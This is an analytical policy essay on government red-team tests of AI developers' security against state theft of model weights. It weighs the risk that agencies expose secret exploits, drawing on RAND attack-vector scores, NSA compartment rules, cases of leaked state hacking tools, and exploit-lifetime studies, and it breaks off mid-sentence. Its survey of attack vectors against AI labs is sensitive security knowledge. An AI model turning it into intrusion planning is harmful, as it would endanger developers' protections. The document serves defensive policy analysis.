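# Protecting Sources and Methods: Do Government Testers Withhold Their Best Capabilities?

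## What are intelligence agencies protecting, and what would a full-strength test use?

Intelligence agencies use the phrase "sources and methods" for the people, places and things that yield intelligence, and for how they collect it. They often guard these more closely than the intelligence itself, because a report can circulate for years without harm, but a rival who works out where it came from can stop the agency from collecting more. Agencies give the same protection to tools for breaking into foreign computers. This creates a problem when a government wants to use those tools on a friendly organisation, with its consent, to test whether its defences would hold against a foreign state. Security professionals call a group authorised to attack a system for this purpose a red team.

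AI developers, the friendly organisations at issue here, most fear losing their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the government would try to steal the weights before real thieves do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, would lead the exercises, together with US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use secret software flaws, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access). They would also run some tests with an insider's credentials, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly.

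Nevo turns to the agencies because they have techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. This creates a problem because agencies have usually kept such techniques to themselves. Nevo gives the exercises a single paragraph and does not discuss what the agencies might lose through them, although elsewhere in the essay Nevo mentions "sensitivities" that have kept the government from sharing some anti-tamper technology.

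Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a proposal that sounds similar. They worry less about theft than about tampering, in which attackers plant hidden behaviour in a model. Teams from the intelligence community would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development pipelines, while private firms would attempt the machine-learning part of the attack on separate test infrastructure. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The paper cites as its precedent Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which an NSA red team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, but it does not specify whether the proposed teams should go further. If they kept to that limit, the test would be a restricted one that left out some methods open to a real state attacker,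 whereas Nevo is plainly asking for an unrestricted test.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a government team attacking an AI developer's own defences. The government's known involvement concerns what the models can do. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, a June executive order told national security agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and invited developers to share qualifying models up to 30 days before wider release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, while the laboratories still "secure and police themselves".

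### The vocabulary

NSA set down its own definitions of the older terms in an internal draft that later leaked, NSA's *National Initiative Protection Program*. In plainer words, and with invented examples:

- A source is a person, place or thing that yields intelligence, such as a technician at a foreign telephone company who hands over network diagrams.
- A method is a means of collecting, processing or passing on intelligence, such as reconstructing what is on a screen from the faint radio signals the monitor gives off.
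- An activity is an operation that draws on one or more sources or methods, together with how well it went: two years of reading a ministry's email with the technician's help, say.

The hacking terms are newer, and people use them more loosely.

- A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, for example an error in the way a phone handles incoming messages.
- An exploit is the code or technique that turns a flaw into access, here a crafted message that takes over the phone. Many people call the exploit a zero-day as well.
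- An implant is hidden software or hardware that keeps an attacker's access open, like a program inside a router that survives a restart.
- Close access means an operation that needs someone or something physically at or near the target. A visitor might swap an engineer's charging cable for a doctored one that gives remote control of the laptop; such cables cost about $180.
- Human recruitment means persuading, paying or coercing an insider to help, as when a foreign service pays a data-centre administrator to copy a key.

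These means of attack are an agency's capabilities. An agency burns a capability when its use or disclosure lets others detect, patch or copy it.

Some exploits are more valuable than others. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, distinguishes flaws specific to one target from flaws in software that nearly everyone runs. The second kind is much harder to find, and a state that has one will use it across many operations, each of which risks exposing it. A red team that finds a flaw in a developer's own internal software can report it freely, because the flaw has little value against anyone else. Reporting a flaw in a common operating system is harder, because it may be supporting operations against several foreign governments at the time.

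### How strong is full strength?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al.) also provides the scale used in most of this debate. It sorts attacks into classes by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it.

| Attacker class | Who | People | Time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it | Independent security layers |
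|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 | not specified |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | not specified |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 | 4 |
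| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 | 8 |

The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations, and RAND says the teams running these have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access built up over decades.

The first security level, SL1, relies largely on modern commercial products, and SL2 on applying industry best practice everywhere. At SL3 a company must assume that some attackers are already inside. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 puts the weights on a network with no outside connection except for production use, and everyone who goes near them is supervised. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that one could "plausibly" claim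 this of an SL5 system. In 2024 it judged SL5 unachievable for the time being. The experts it consulted disagreed widely, which is a fair argument for running the experiment. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied it unchanged to protecting research know-how.

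A full-strength test is therefore a test at OC5, and no quarterly exercise can reach that level through its own labor alone. Fifty testers working for three months put in about 12 person-years, compared with 3,000 for a thousand people working for three years. But RAND also points out that a state that already owns its tools and infrastructure can mount another attack for far less than they cost to develop, so a short test could narrow the gap by borrowing them. These existing tools and infrastructure give a government red team its main advantage over a commercial one, and they are also what the agencies have most reason to withhold.

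### What the stock consists of

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They fall into six groups when sorted by what an attacker must already have.

| What the attacker needs | RAND's attack vectors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge and ordinary tools | Flaws with a patch the target has not installed; reported flaws without a full patch; social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; widening existing access; configuration mistakes; less secure copies of the data; weaker alternative logins; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; model distillation | 12 |
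| Secret knowledge of flaws | Individual zero-days; zero-days at scale; encryption or authentication flaws; code flaws in access control; secret material that undermines a protocol; flaws in machine-learning software | 6 |
| A position inside the supply chain | Deliberate backdoors in algorithms or products; sabotaged machine-learning components; services and equipment; third-party code; vendors who hold information | 5 |
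| Close access or interception | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side channels such as stray emissions; wiretaps; direct access to machines; planted portable devices; devices in other locations; evading physical access controls; breaking hardware protections | 8 |
| People | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves | 5 |
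| Armed force | Break-in; military takeover | 2 |

A restricted test on the Eligible Receiver model covers roughly the first group, and a good commercial firm already covers much of it. Secret capabilities matter for the other groups, but more for some than for others.

RAND and its experts scored how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack vector, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security. Crime syndicates score almost as high as top-priority state operations for individual zero-days (4 against 5), but much lower for access to zero-days at scale (2 against 5). The gaps are widest, at 1 against 5, for evading physical access controls, getting one's own candidate hired, and exerting leverage over the organisation.

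The same pattern appears in the vectors that only states can use. Nine score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND gives the number as eight in its text, but its table shows nine). Seven of the nine involve physical access, stray emissions, armed force or people, and the other two are deliberate backdoors and model extraction. If the scores are roughly right, a test in which NSA used every zero-day it owns, but nobody broke into a building or recruited an employee, would still leave out most of what separates a top state from a competent criminal gang. Nevo therefore seems right to include physical intrusion and the CIA.

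The scores are open to question because they summarise opinion and date from 2024. Opinion diverged most on the attackers at the top of the scale and on the vectors outside ordinary computer security, with side channels and zero-days at scale especially contentious. The supply of software flaws has also changed since then. Defense One reports that Anthropic held back the first version of its Mythos model because it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, and that other developers then released models with similar abilities. According to KIRO 7, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the general who heads both NSA and Cyber Command. A red team with such a model can find new flaws for a test without using the agency's own stock. Individual zero-days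 are therefore a smaller part of the problem than they were when RAND drew up its table, but this doesn't help with the groups that depend on physical access or on people.

No outside list of attack vectors can be complete, either. RAND assumes there are further vectors unknown to security experts, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A true OC5 test would include some of these undisclosed attacks, and an outsider reading the test plan could not tell if they were missing.

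### How the secrets are divided up

Agencies keep their best tools in compartments, groups of secrets that only named and specially briefed people may see, so a high clearance alone does not give access to them. The leaked NSA draft describes one such arrangement, the Sentry Eagle programme, which covered six sub-compartments shared between NSA and the part of US Strategic Command that then planned attacks on enemy networks.

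The draft is old. The date on its cover, 23 November 2004, is that of the classification manual from which it takes its markings. Its declassification date, 24 May 2031, would fit a text written in May 2006 if the drafters applied the common 25-year term. Either way, it predates Cyber Command, and the names and boundaries of the compartments may well have changed since. Nobody outside NSA can tell whether the agency adopted it in this form. The draft is still useful because it lays out, fact by fact, what NSA considered more and less secret, though it contains no rule about which tools a red team may use.

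The drafters sorted facts into four colours. Green facts may go to the public, and blue ones are unclassified but for official use only. Red facts are classified, from Confidential to Top Secret, and are for people with the right clearance and a need to know. Black facts belong to Sentry Eagle.

General facts about NSA's red teams are blue, and the teams' results are red, at the level of Secret. The fact that NSA breaks into computers is green, and the fact that it works with the CIA and FBI on close-access operations is Secret. But the fact that it is exploiting a specific flaw in a product such as a firewall or an operating system is black, in a compartment called Sentry Hawk, and so are the description and location of any implant. The identities of human agents are in Sentry Osprey, and the names of companies that help make products exploitable are in Sentry Owl. The section on codebreaking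 shows the priorities most clearly, because it marks intelligence from a broken foreign cipher as red but the weakness that let NSA break it as black.

If a red team working under these rules wanted to use a Hawk exploit on an AI developer, someone would first have to brief the testers into the compartment. The developer's security staff, who would not be briefed, might then see the exploit at work in their own logs. Afterwards the team would have to report how it got in. A Secret report could record that the attack succeeded, but naming the flaw would disclose information that NSA allowed only "a limited number of selected U.S. Government officials" outside the agency to know, and only with approval from the top of the agency or the programme's security officer. Nevo wants companies to repair critical findings rapidly, but a private company's engineers are not government officials, so under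 the draft's terms the engineer responsible for the repair could not learn which flaw to fix.

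## How did earlier state hacking tools become public?

Agencies already risk exposing a tool to defenders every time they use it on a real target. In eight well-known cases since 2010, state hacking tools became public in one of three ways: defenders discovered them after use on a target, someone stole or leaked them from the agency that owned them, or they got out through a company that supplied them. A test mainly adds to the risk of discovery, because it puts the tool on one more network. It makes theft from the agency more likely only if it creates more copies and gives more people access to them, and it barely changes the odds that a contractor's employee will sell the product.

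Analysts, journalists or rival governments have linked all eight cases to the United States or its close allies, with widely varying confidence. Other states lose tools too. In May 2023, for example, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a years-long campaign in which Russia's FSB security service used malware called Snake (Fortune, 2023).

### Discovery on a target

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant by altering the controllers that ran them. Contractors whose computers were infected carried it in on flash drives. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel built it, but neither government has acknowledged this. According to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, Stuxnet came to light in mid-2010, when VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian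 security firm, was troubleshooting computers in Iran that kept crashing and rebooting and found a handful of malicious files on one of them.

Stuxnet had been in circulation for years by then. The oldest known version reached a malware-scanning service in November 2007 and may have been operating two years earlier, but nobody recognised it. In July 2009 an engineer at one of the infected contractors complained on a Siemens user forum that every PC at the company showed the same error and that flash drives seemed to spread it, but virus scanners found nothing.

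The worm was probably discovered because it began to spread faster. The American antivirus company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and the March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of them. That version was the first to exploit a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, and it was the one VirusBlokAda caught. As more machines were infected, it became more likely that one would crash and someone would investigate. By late September about 100,000 machines carried the worm, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

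Within five weeks of VirusBlokAda's report on 17 June, Verisign had revoked the two certificates that made Stuxnet's drivers look legitimate. Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw in August and a flaw in the Windows print spooler in September. Symantec counted four unpatched Windows flaws in all, but a trojan called Zlob had already exploited the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had printed details of the print-spooler flaw in April 2009. Symantec also thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone noticed, so the exploits themselves may have been a modest loss to them.

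The exposure of Stuxnet's code mattered more, because analysts could now compare other programs with it. In October 2011 a university laboratory in Budapest alerted Symantec to a spying program called Duqu. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere concluded in *W32.Duqu* that the program was written by either Stuxnet's creators or people with access to Stuxnet's source code.

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky discovered partly by luck that Stuxnet was linked to Flame, a large espionage program that surfaced in 2012. It recounts in *Back to Stuxnet* that in October 2010 its automatic sorting system classified an odd new sample as a Stuxnet variant. Its analysts saw no resemblance, blamed the system and renamed the file. While looking for older relatives of Flame in 2012, they found the file again and checked what the system had matched it to. The match was resource 207, a component present in the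 2009 version of Stuxnet but not in the 2010 versions. It turned out to be an early Flame module, with the same routine for decrypting text and the same code for infecting flash drives. Kaspersky had said publicly two weeks earlier that it saw no strong similarity between Flame and Stuxnet, but it now concluded that two separate teams had shared source code in 2009.

Regin, a spying platform that Symantec and Kaspersky described in November 2014, was also discovered through crashes. The Finnish firm F-Secure recalled finding it in early 2009 on a customer's server in northern Europe that kept showing the Windows crash screen. Security companies therefore had pieces of Regin for more than five years before anyone published, and Symantec dated its use to 2008 at the latest. The Intercept tied it to a break-in by the British agency GCHQ at the Belgian telephone company Belgacom. In January 2015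 Der Spiegel printed the code of a keystroke logger from the files that Edward Snowden took from NSA, and Kaspersky found that it matched a Regin plug-in. These publications exposed a platform that could spy on the equipment running mobile-phone networks. It is unclear how much of it the operators were still using, since Symantec saw the first version disappear abruptly in 2011 and a newer one appear from 2013.

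Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group while studying Regin. A computer in the Middle East had spyware from so many states that the analysts named it the "Magnet of Threats", and one module on it matched no malware family they knew. That module led them to a set of tools in use since at least 2001, which Kaspersky described in February 2015. One tool rewrote hard drive firmware so that it could survive a reinstallation of the operating system. A worm called Fanny used two zero-days before Stuxnet did. Kaspersky did not attribute the tools to NSA, though most outside analysts did.

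Operation Triangulation targeted Kaspersky itself. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, the company was monitoring its own office Wi-Fi traffic when it noticed suspicious activity from several iPhones. The investigation took over six months and recovered an implant and several zero-days, which Apple patched. Kaspersky dated the oldest traces to 2019 and the discovery to the start of 2023. The FSB blamed the United States. Fortune could not confirm the allegation, and NSA declined to comment, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*.

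According to the public accounts of these four cases, no defender caught the break-in as it happened. Crashes exposed Stuxnet and Regin, odd network traffic exposed Triangulation, and analysts found the Equation Group's tools while examining a machine for another reason. This is mildly reassuring for a test, because a tool that goes undetected for years across many targets has a small chance of discovery in any one week on any one network, and a test lasts weeks. The testers can also remove their tools afterwards and agree with the company on what happens to the logs.

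But an AI developer preparing for such a test would be watching much more closely than an Iranian contractor was in 2009. The closest comparison is Kaspersky's office, where specialists detected a tool of this class from its network traffic alone. A developer that followed RAND's advice to restrict how fast data can leave would be monitoring the same kind of traffic.

Agencies reuse decryption routines, internal names and whole modules, so a sample that a company or its antivirus supplier keeps after a test could help someone recognise unrelated operations. To limit the damage, an agency would have to build the test tool from separate code, which would reduce the saving from borrowing existing tools.

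### Theft or leak from the agency

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put NSA hacking tools online, giving away a batch of tools for breaking into firewalls and offering the rest at auction. The newest of those files dated from 2013, so someone may have held copies for about three years. The leak also confirmed earlier investigations. Kaspersky matched the encryption routines to the Equation Group's, and The Intercept found that the code contained a 16-character string that an NSA manual from Snowden's files instructed operators to use.

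Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were pursuing a theory that an NSA operative had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation, where Russian hackers found them. If that is right, even this apparent theft began with careless use in the field. A red team could make the same mistake, because it must also launch its attacks from computers outside the agency.

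The most damaging release came in April 2017. It included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service that let an attacker run code on a machine over the network without the user doing anything. The Washington Post reported that NSA had used it for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch a month before the release, but many machines still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to encrypt files and demand ransom in about 150 countries. NotPetya followed in June and destroyed data at companies around the world, causing about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. It also stole passwords, which let it reach patched machines. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links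 NotPetya to Russia.

In the spring of 2016, a CIA employee took at least 180 gigabytes of data from the agency's hacking unit. The CIA learned of the theft only in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the unit's documents and tools under the name Vault 7, including a library of techniques borrowed from other hackers. A CIA task force reported that October that the unit's security had been "woefully lax", and Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its report in 2020. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on portable storage and had not compartmentalized most of its sensitive cyber weapons. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". In February 2024 a judge sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former developer in the unit, to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly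 for possessing child sexual abuse material.

Outside analysts again used the leak to identify past operations. Symantec had been following a group it called Longhorn, and in April 2017 it reported that Longhorn's tools matched development dates and technical specifications in the Vault 7 documents. Symantec had seen the group infect at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

As far as anyone outside government knows, neither theft started with a test, but the task force's findings are relevant to how agencies should run tests. The leaked NSA draft on Sentry Eagle put exploits for specific products into a compartment. The CIA's unit kept most of its hacking tools outside any compartment, and one employee could take a large share of them. A test programme would need to brief more people and copy tools onto more machines. If an agency makes the test team one more group with access to a shared library,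 it adds to the weakness that Schulte exploited. Giving the team only the few tools it needs would add much less risk.

### Leaks through a supplier

Governments buy many of their exploits. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops them for the United States and a few allies. Peter Williams, who had earlier worked for Australia's counterpart to the NSA, became Trenchant's general manager in 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. A judge sentenced him to 87 months on 24 February 2026.

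Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the method in more detail, based on court records. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied it onto a portable drive at the Washington and Sydney offices, removed identifying details on a personal computer, and sent it to the broker, Operation Zero, under the name John Taylor. The first contract, in 2022, was worth about $240,000, and in a December 2023 contract the broker promised $2 million. The broker also paid for updates that kept the exploits working.

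Trenchant was slow to find the thief. In October 2024 the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its tools, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, and the company had Williams oversee the inquiry. Williams sold at least one more exploit in June 2025, days before meeting the FBI. At some point Williams had also noticed a South Korean broker using code that Williams had written and sold to the Russians, so the tools had already spread beyond the Russian buyer. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

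The Justice Department puts the contractor's loss at $35 million, but Zero Day could not establish how it reached that figure. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, calls the episode almost as serious as a leak directly from an intelligence agency. Uren expects governments to keep buying exploits because few agencies can develop all they need, and says secrets are arguably less likely to leak from agencies than from firms. The Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 leaks count against that last claim, since both exposed agencies' own tools.

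Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones that open a malicious web page, may be what became of some of Trenchant's work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in it. They form five full chains, each a series of exploits that together take over a phone, and between them they cover iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google watched three different groups use the kit during 2025:

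- In February a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it in highly targeted operations.
- In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites, which served it only to selected iPhone users.
- By the end of the year criminals operating from China were serving it to any iPhone that opened their fake finance sites. In one instance they deployed a debug version by mistake, with the developers' internal code names still readable, and Google learned the kit's name from it.

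Google does not name the kit's maker. It says how the kit spread is "unclear" and suggests an active market in second-hand zero-days. It reports that the developers wrote their comments in native English and that two of the exploits target flaws also used in Triangulation. The Justice Department did not mention Coruna or identify the eight components in its announcement.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. Rocky Cole of the mobile security firm iVerify, which studied the kit separately, reached a similar view from the code. Cole told CyberScoop that the code's quality and in-jokes were reminiscent of American developers, and Nextgov quotes Cole calling a US origin "a good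 bet, though certainly not a sure bet".

Kaspersky then compared the code and found that one of Coruna's five exploits for the kernel, the core of an operating system, is an updated version of the exploit from Triangulation. Kaspersky (2026) says it is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Two weeks earlier, the security podcasters Gray and Boileau had accepted in *The Coruna exploits are truly exquisite* that Coruna came from L3Harris but said that Triangulation seemingly did not. Kaspersky's comparison makes it harder to maintain that the two have separate origins, unless another party had already acquired the exploit. The comparison still does not show who ran Triangulation, since a supplier can sell the same exploit to several governments.

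Coruna therefore likely originated at Trenchant. It is plausible that Williams leaked it, because the dates fit and a Russian group was among its users, but no public document establishes that he did.

The kit also shows that the exposure of Triangulation did its makers little lasting harm. Two of the kernel exploits date from after the discovery, and the code checks for processors that Apple released in the autumn of 2023. The developers lost one set of exploits but kept the framework, and they had replacements by about the end of 2023.

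The harm to iPhone owners is still growing, although Apple had fixed the last of the flaws by May 2024. iVerify estimated in March 2026 that Coruna had affected at least 42,000 devices. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation that used exploits from Coruna and a similar kit, DarkSword, against phones in over 47 countries. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reports that, according to a security firm, criminal attacks now make up most of its detections of such spyware. On 30 November WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update. WhatsApp did not name the malware, but The Hacker News, in *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026), considers Coruna and DarkSword the likely cause.

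Supplier leaks weaken the case for withholding a tool from a test. From 2022 onwards, an agency could have kept Trenchant's exploits off every friendly network to protect them, while a Russian broker already had some for sale.

### The cases compared

For tools that defenders discovered, "time hidden" in the table is the time from first known use to publication. For stolen tools, it is the time from the theft, or from the date of the newest stolen file, until the owner or the public found out.

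| Case | Route | Time hidden | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Discovery on a target | At least 2½ years | Microsoft patched the flaws; shared code exposed Duqu and Flame |
| Regin (2014) | Discovery on a target | About 6 years | Defenders could search for it; a Snowden file tied it to NSA and its partners |
| Equation Group (2015) | Discovery on a target | About 14 years | Analysts described a whole family of tools |
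| Triangulation (2023) | Discovery on a target | About 4 years | Apple patched the flaws; the makers wrote new exploits |
| Shadow Brokers (2016–17) | Theft or leak from the agency | About 3 years for the first batch | WannaCry and NotPetya reused EternalBlue |
| Vault 7 (2017) | Theft by an employee | About 1 year | WikiLeaks published CIA tools; analysts identified past operations |
| Trenchant (2024–26) | Theft at a supplier | About 2½ years | Eight components reached a Russian broker |
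| Coruna (2026) | Probably a supplier | Unknown; Google first saw parts in February 2025 | Spies and then criminals attacked iPhones in bulk |

### Has a test on a friendly network ever exposed a tool?

None of the eight cases is known to have begun that way. The closest publicly known incident was apparently an accident. The antivirus company Symantec saw Longhorn's malware infect one computer in the United States, and someone launched an uninstaller within hours. No tool became public as a result.

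This clean record is weak evidence of safety, partly because those who exposed earlier tools had reasons to publicize them. Antivirus companies win customers by describing what they find, and WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted attention. But a company that found an NSA exploit in its logs during an agreed test would have promised secrecy beforehand. It would tell the agency, which would classify the incident.

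A leak that began with a test might also be impossible to recognise. Google cannot say how Coruna got from one user to the next, and the origin of the Shadow Brokers' files is still unsettled after ten years. If a foreign service had copied a tool during a test and used it quietly, the public would at most see an unexplained attack some years later. Given the long delays in the table, a leak from a 2024 test might well not have surfaced yet.

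The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of tests. As an invented example, suppose agencies had run 20 tests with secret tools and every exposure became public. Even if each test carried a 14 per cent risk of exposure, all 20 would pass without one about one time in 20, so a clean record could not comfortably rule out a risk that high. If only one exposure in four became public and traceable to a test, the record could not comfortably rule out a risk of 56 per cent. Nobody outside government knows how many such tests there have been. If red teams have mostly kept to public tools, as the NSA team did in Eligible Receiver 97, the number may be close to zero, and a clean record would be likely whether the risk is large or small.

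## What does an agency lose when a capability is exposed, and when is a test worth it?

When outsiders learn of a capability, the agency loses the years of use that remained and has to pay for a replacement. It sometimes also loses other operations that relied on the same methods. Researchers have measured how long software exploits last and estimated what they cost. Agencies publish nothing comparable for hardware implants or recruited people, where one exposure can do much more harm.

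### How one use burns a capability

Some writers argue that an attacker can use a hacking tool only once, because the target will then fix the flaw. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out how much has to happen first. With the tracing of older operations added at the end, the sequence runs like this:

1. A log or sensor on the target's network records some trace of the attack, such as a crash, a strange file or a connection to an unfamiliar server.
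2. Someone notices the trace and recognises it as an attack.
3. Analysts take the tool apart, find the flaw it exploits and write signatures, which are patterns that security software can search for.
4. The maker of the flawed product writes a patch, and customers install it.
5. Analysts run the signatures over older records and find earlier operations that used the same tool.

The sequence can stall at any step, as it did for years with Stuxnet. Patches can also be slow. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research in which about 30 per cent of published flaws still had no patch after a month.

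An agency can lose more when defenders trace its old operations than it loses with the flaw itself. According to Recorded Future's *The 4th in the 5th*, defenders who find a single indicator of compromise, such as a file name or a server address, can uncover an entire break-in. If the agency reused code or servers, defenders can trace other operations too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* lists two losses from disclosing a flaw: the labour that went into the exploit and the operational secrets revealed with it.

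When a company consents to a test, the agency can interrupt the sequence early by controlling the logs. But if the company must also fix what the testers find, as Nevo proposes, the sequence can skip to the fourth step. If the flaw is in a commercial firewall, the maker's patch will also reach the agency's foreign targets, so the agency will have deliberately given up the exploit, however stealthy the test was.

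Testers can sometimes give the company some protection without naming the flaw, by telling it to switch off a service or put another barrier behind the firewall. This does not protect other users of the firewall, but the agency risks only accidental exposure of the flaw.

### How long would the exploit have lasted?

The public data closest to an agency's own stock of exploits come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Ablon and Bogart, two RAND researchers, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* reports that BUSBY had supplied exploits to nation states and that many of its members had worked for them.

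Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 of the exploits that the average one survives 6.9 years after its discovery (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter last no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders averaged only 1.4 years, though this figure may be based on a handful of purchases.

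An agency would lose less by testing with exploits that are about to expire anyway. Ablon and Bogart looked for characteristics that would identify such exploits, comparing types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit. None predicted a long or short life with statistical significance. They caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

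They also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. Outsiders disclosed 5.76 per cent of the stock in the median year, 0.87 per cent in the median 90-day period, and about 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

The yearly rate and the average lifetime don't quite match. If 5.76 per cent of exploits died every year, the average exploit would last almost 17 years, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5 per cent die each year. The mismatch is probably partly because 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly rates that varied a lot, and because the stock used to calculate it included exploits whose status was unknown. For a typical exploit, the higher rate is probably safer to plan with.

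Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery than RAND did. They examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

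Several differences between the studies help to explain the gap:

- Herr and colleagues counted any two finders, including Google's own automated testing system. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases where the public found something that BUSBY already had.
- Many people who report bugs use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and people with similar tools tend to find similar flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques.
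- The bug trackers contain serious flaws whether or not anyone could build a reliable attack on them. BUSBY's flaws had all gone into exploits, and some may have been harder to find.

However, Herr and colleagues' rates would probably have been higher over a full year. They could count duplicates only between the first report and the public patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already fixed.

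Herr and colleagues decline to apply their rates to intelligence agencies. They note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools, but advise readers to treat the resulting 20 per cent sceptically. Neither study measures how many of the agency's flaws a rival state also holds, which is the overlap that matters most for an AI developer. The data omit any discovery that a rival keeps secret.

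Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found much shorter lifetimes in a later RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. They collected 233 flaws, most of which attackers had exploited, and measured the time from the last major software release before each flaw's discovery to its patch. The median was 58 days for web development software, 63 for desktop software, 91 for phones, 510 for business infrastructure such as mail servers, and 1,169 for home routers and similar devices.

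These figures are lower than BUSBY's largely because of how the researchers chose the flaws. Every flaw in the Marine Corps data had a patch, so the sample left out any that were still secret, whereas more than half of BUSBY's were still unknown to the public. The study is more useful for comparing products. It found that flaws lasted significantly longer in infrastructure than in most other software, though from only 18 flaws. An attacker would probably have to get through such infrastructure to reach an AI developer's weights.

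### Use it now or keep it?

Axelrod and Iliev built a simple model of this choice for states that hold what they call cyber resources, which include insiders as well as exploits. A resource's stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and its persistence, P, is the probability if its owner doesn't.

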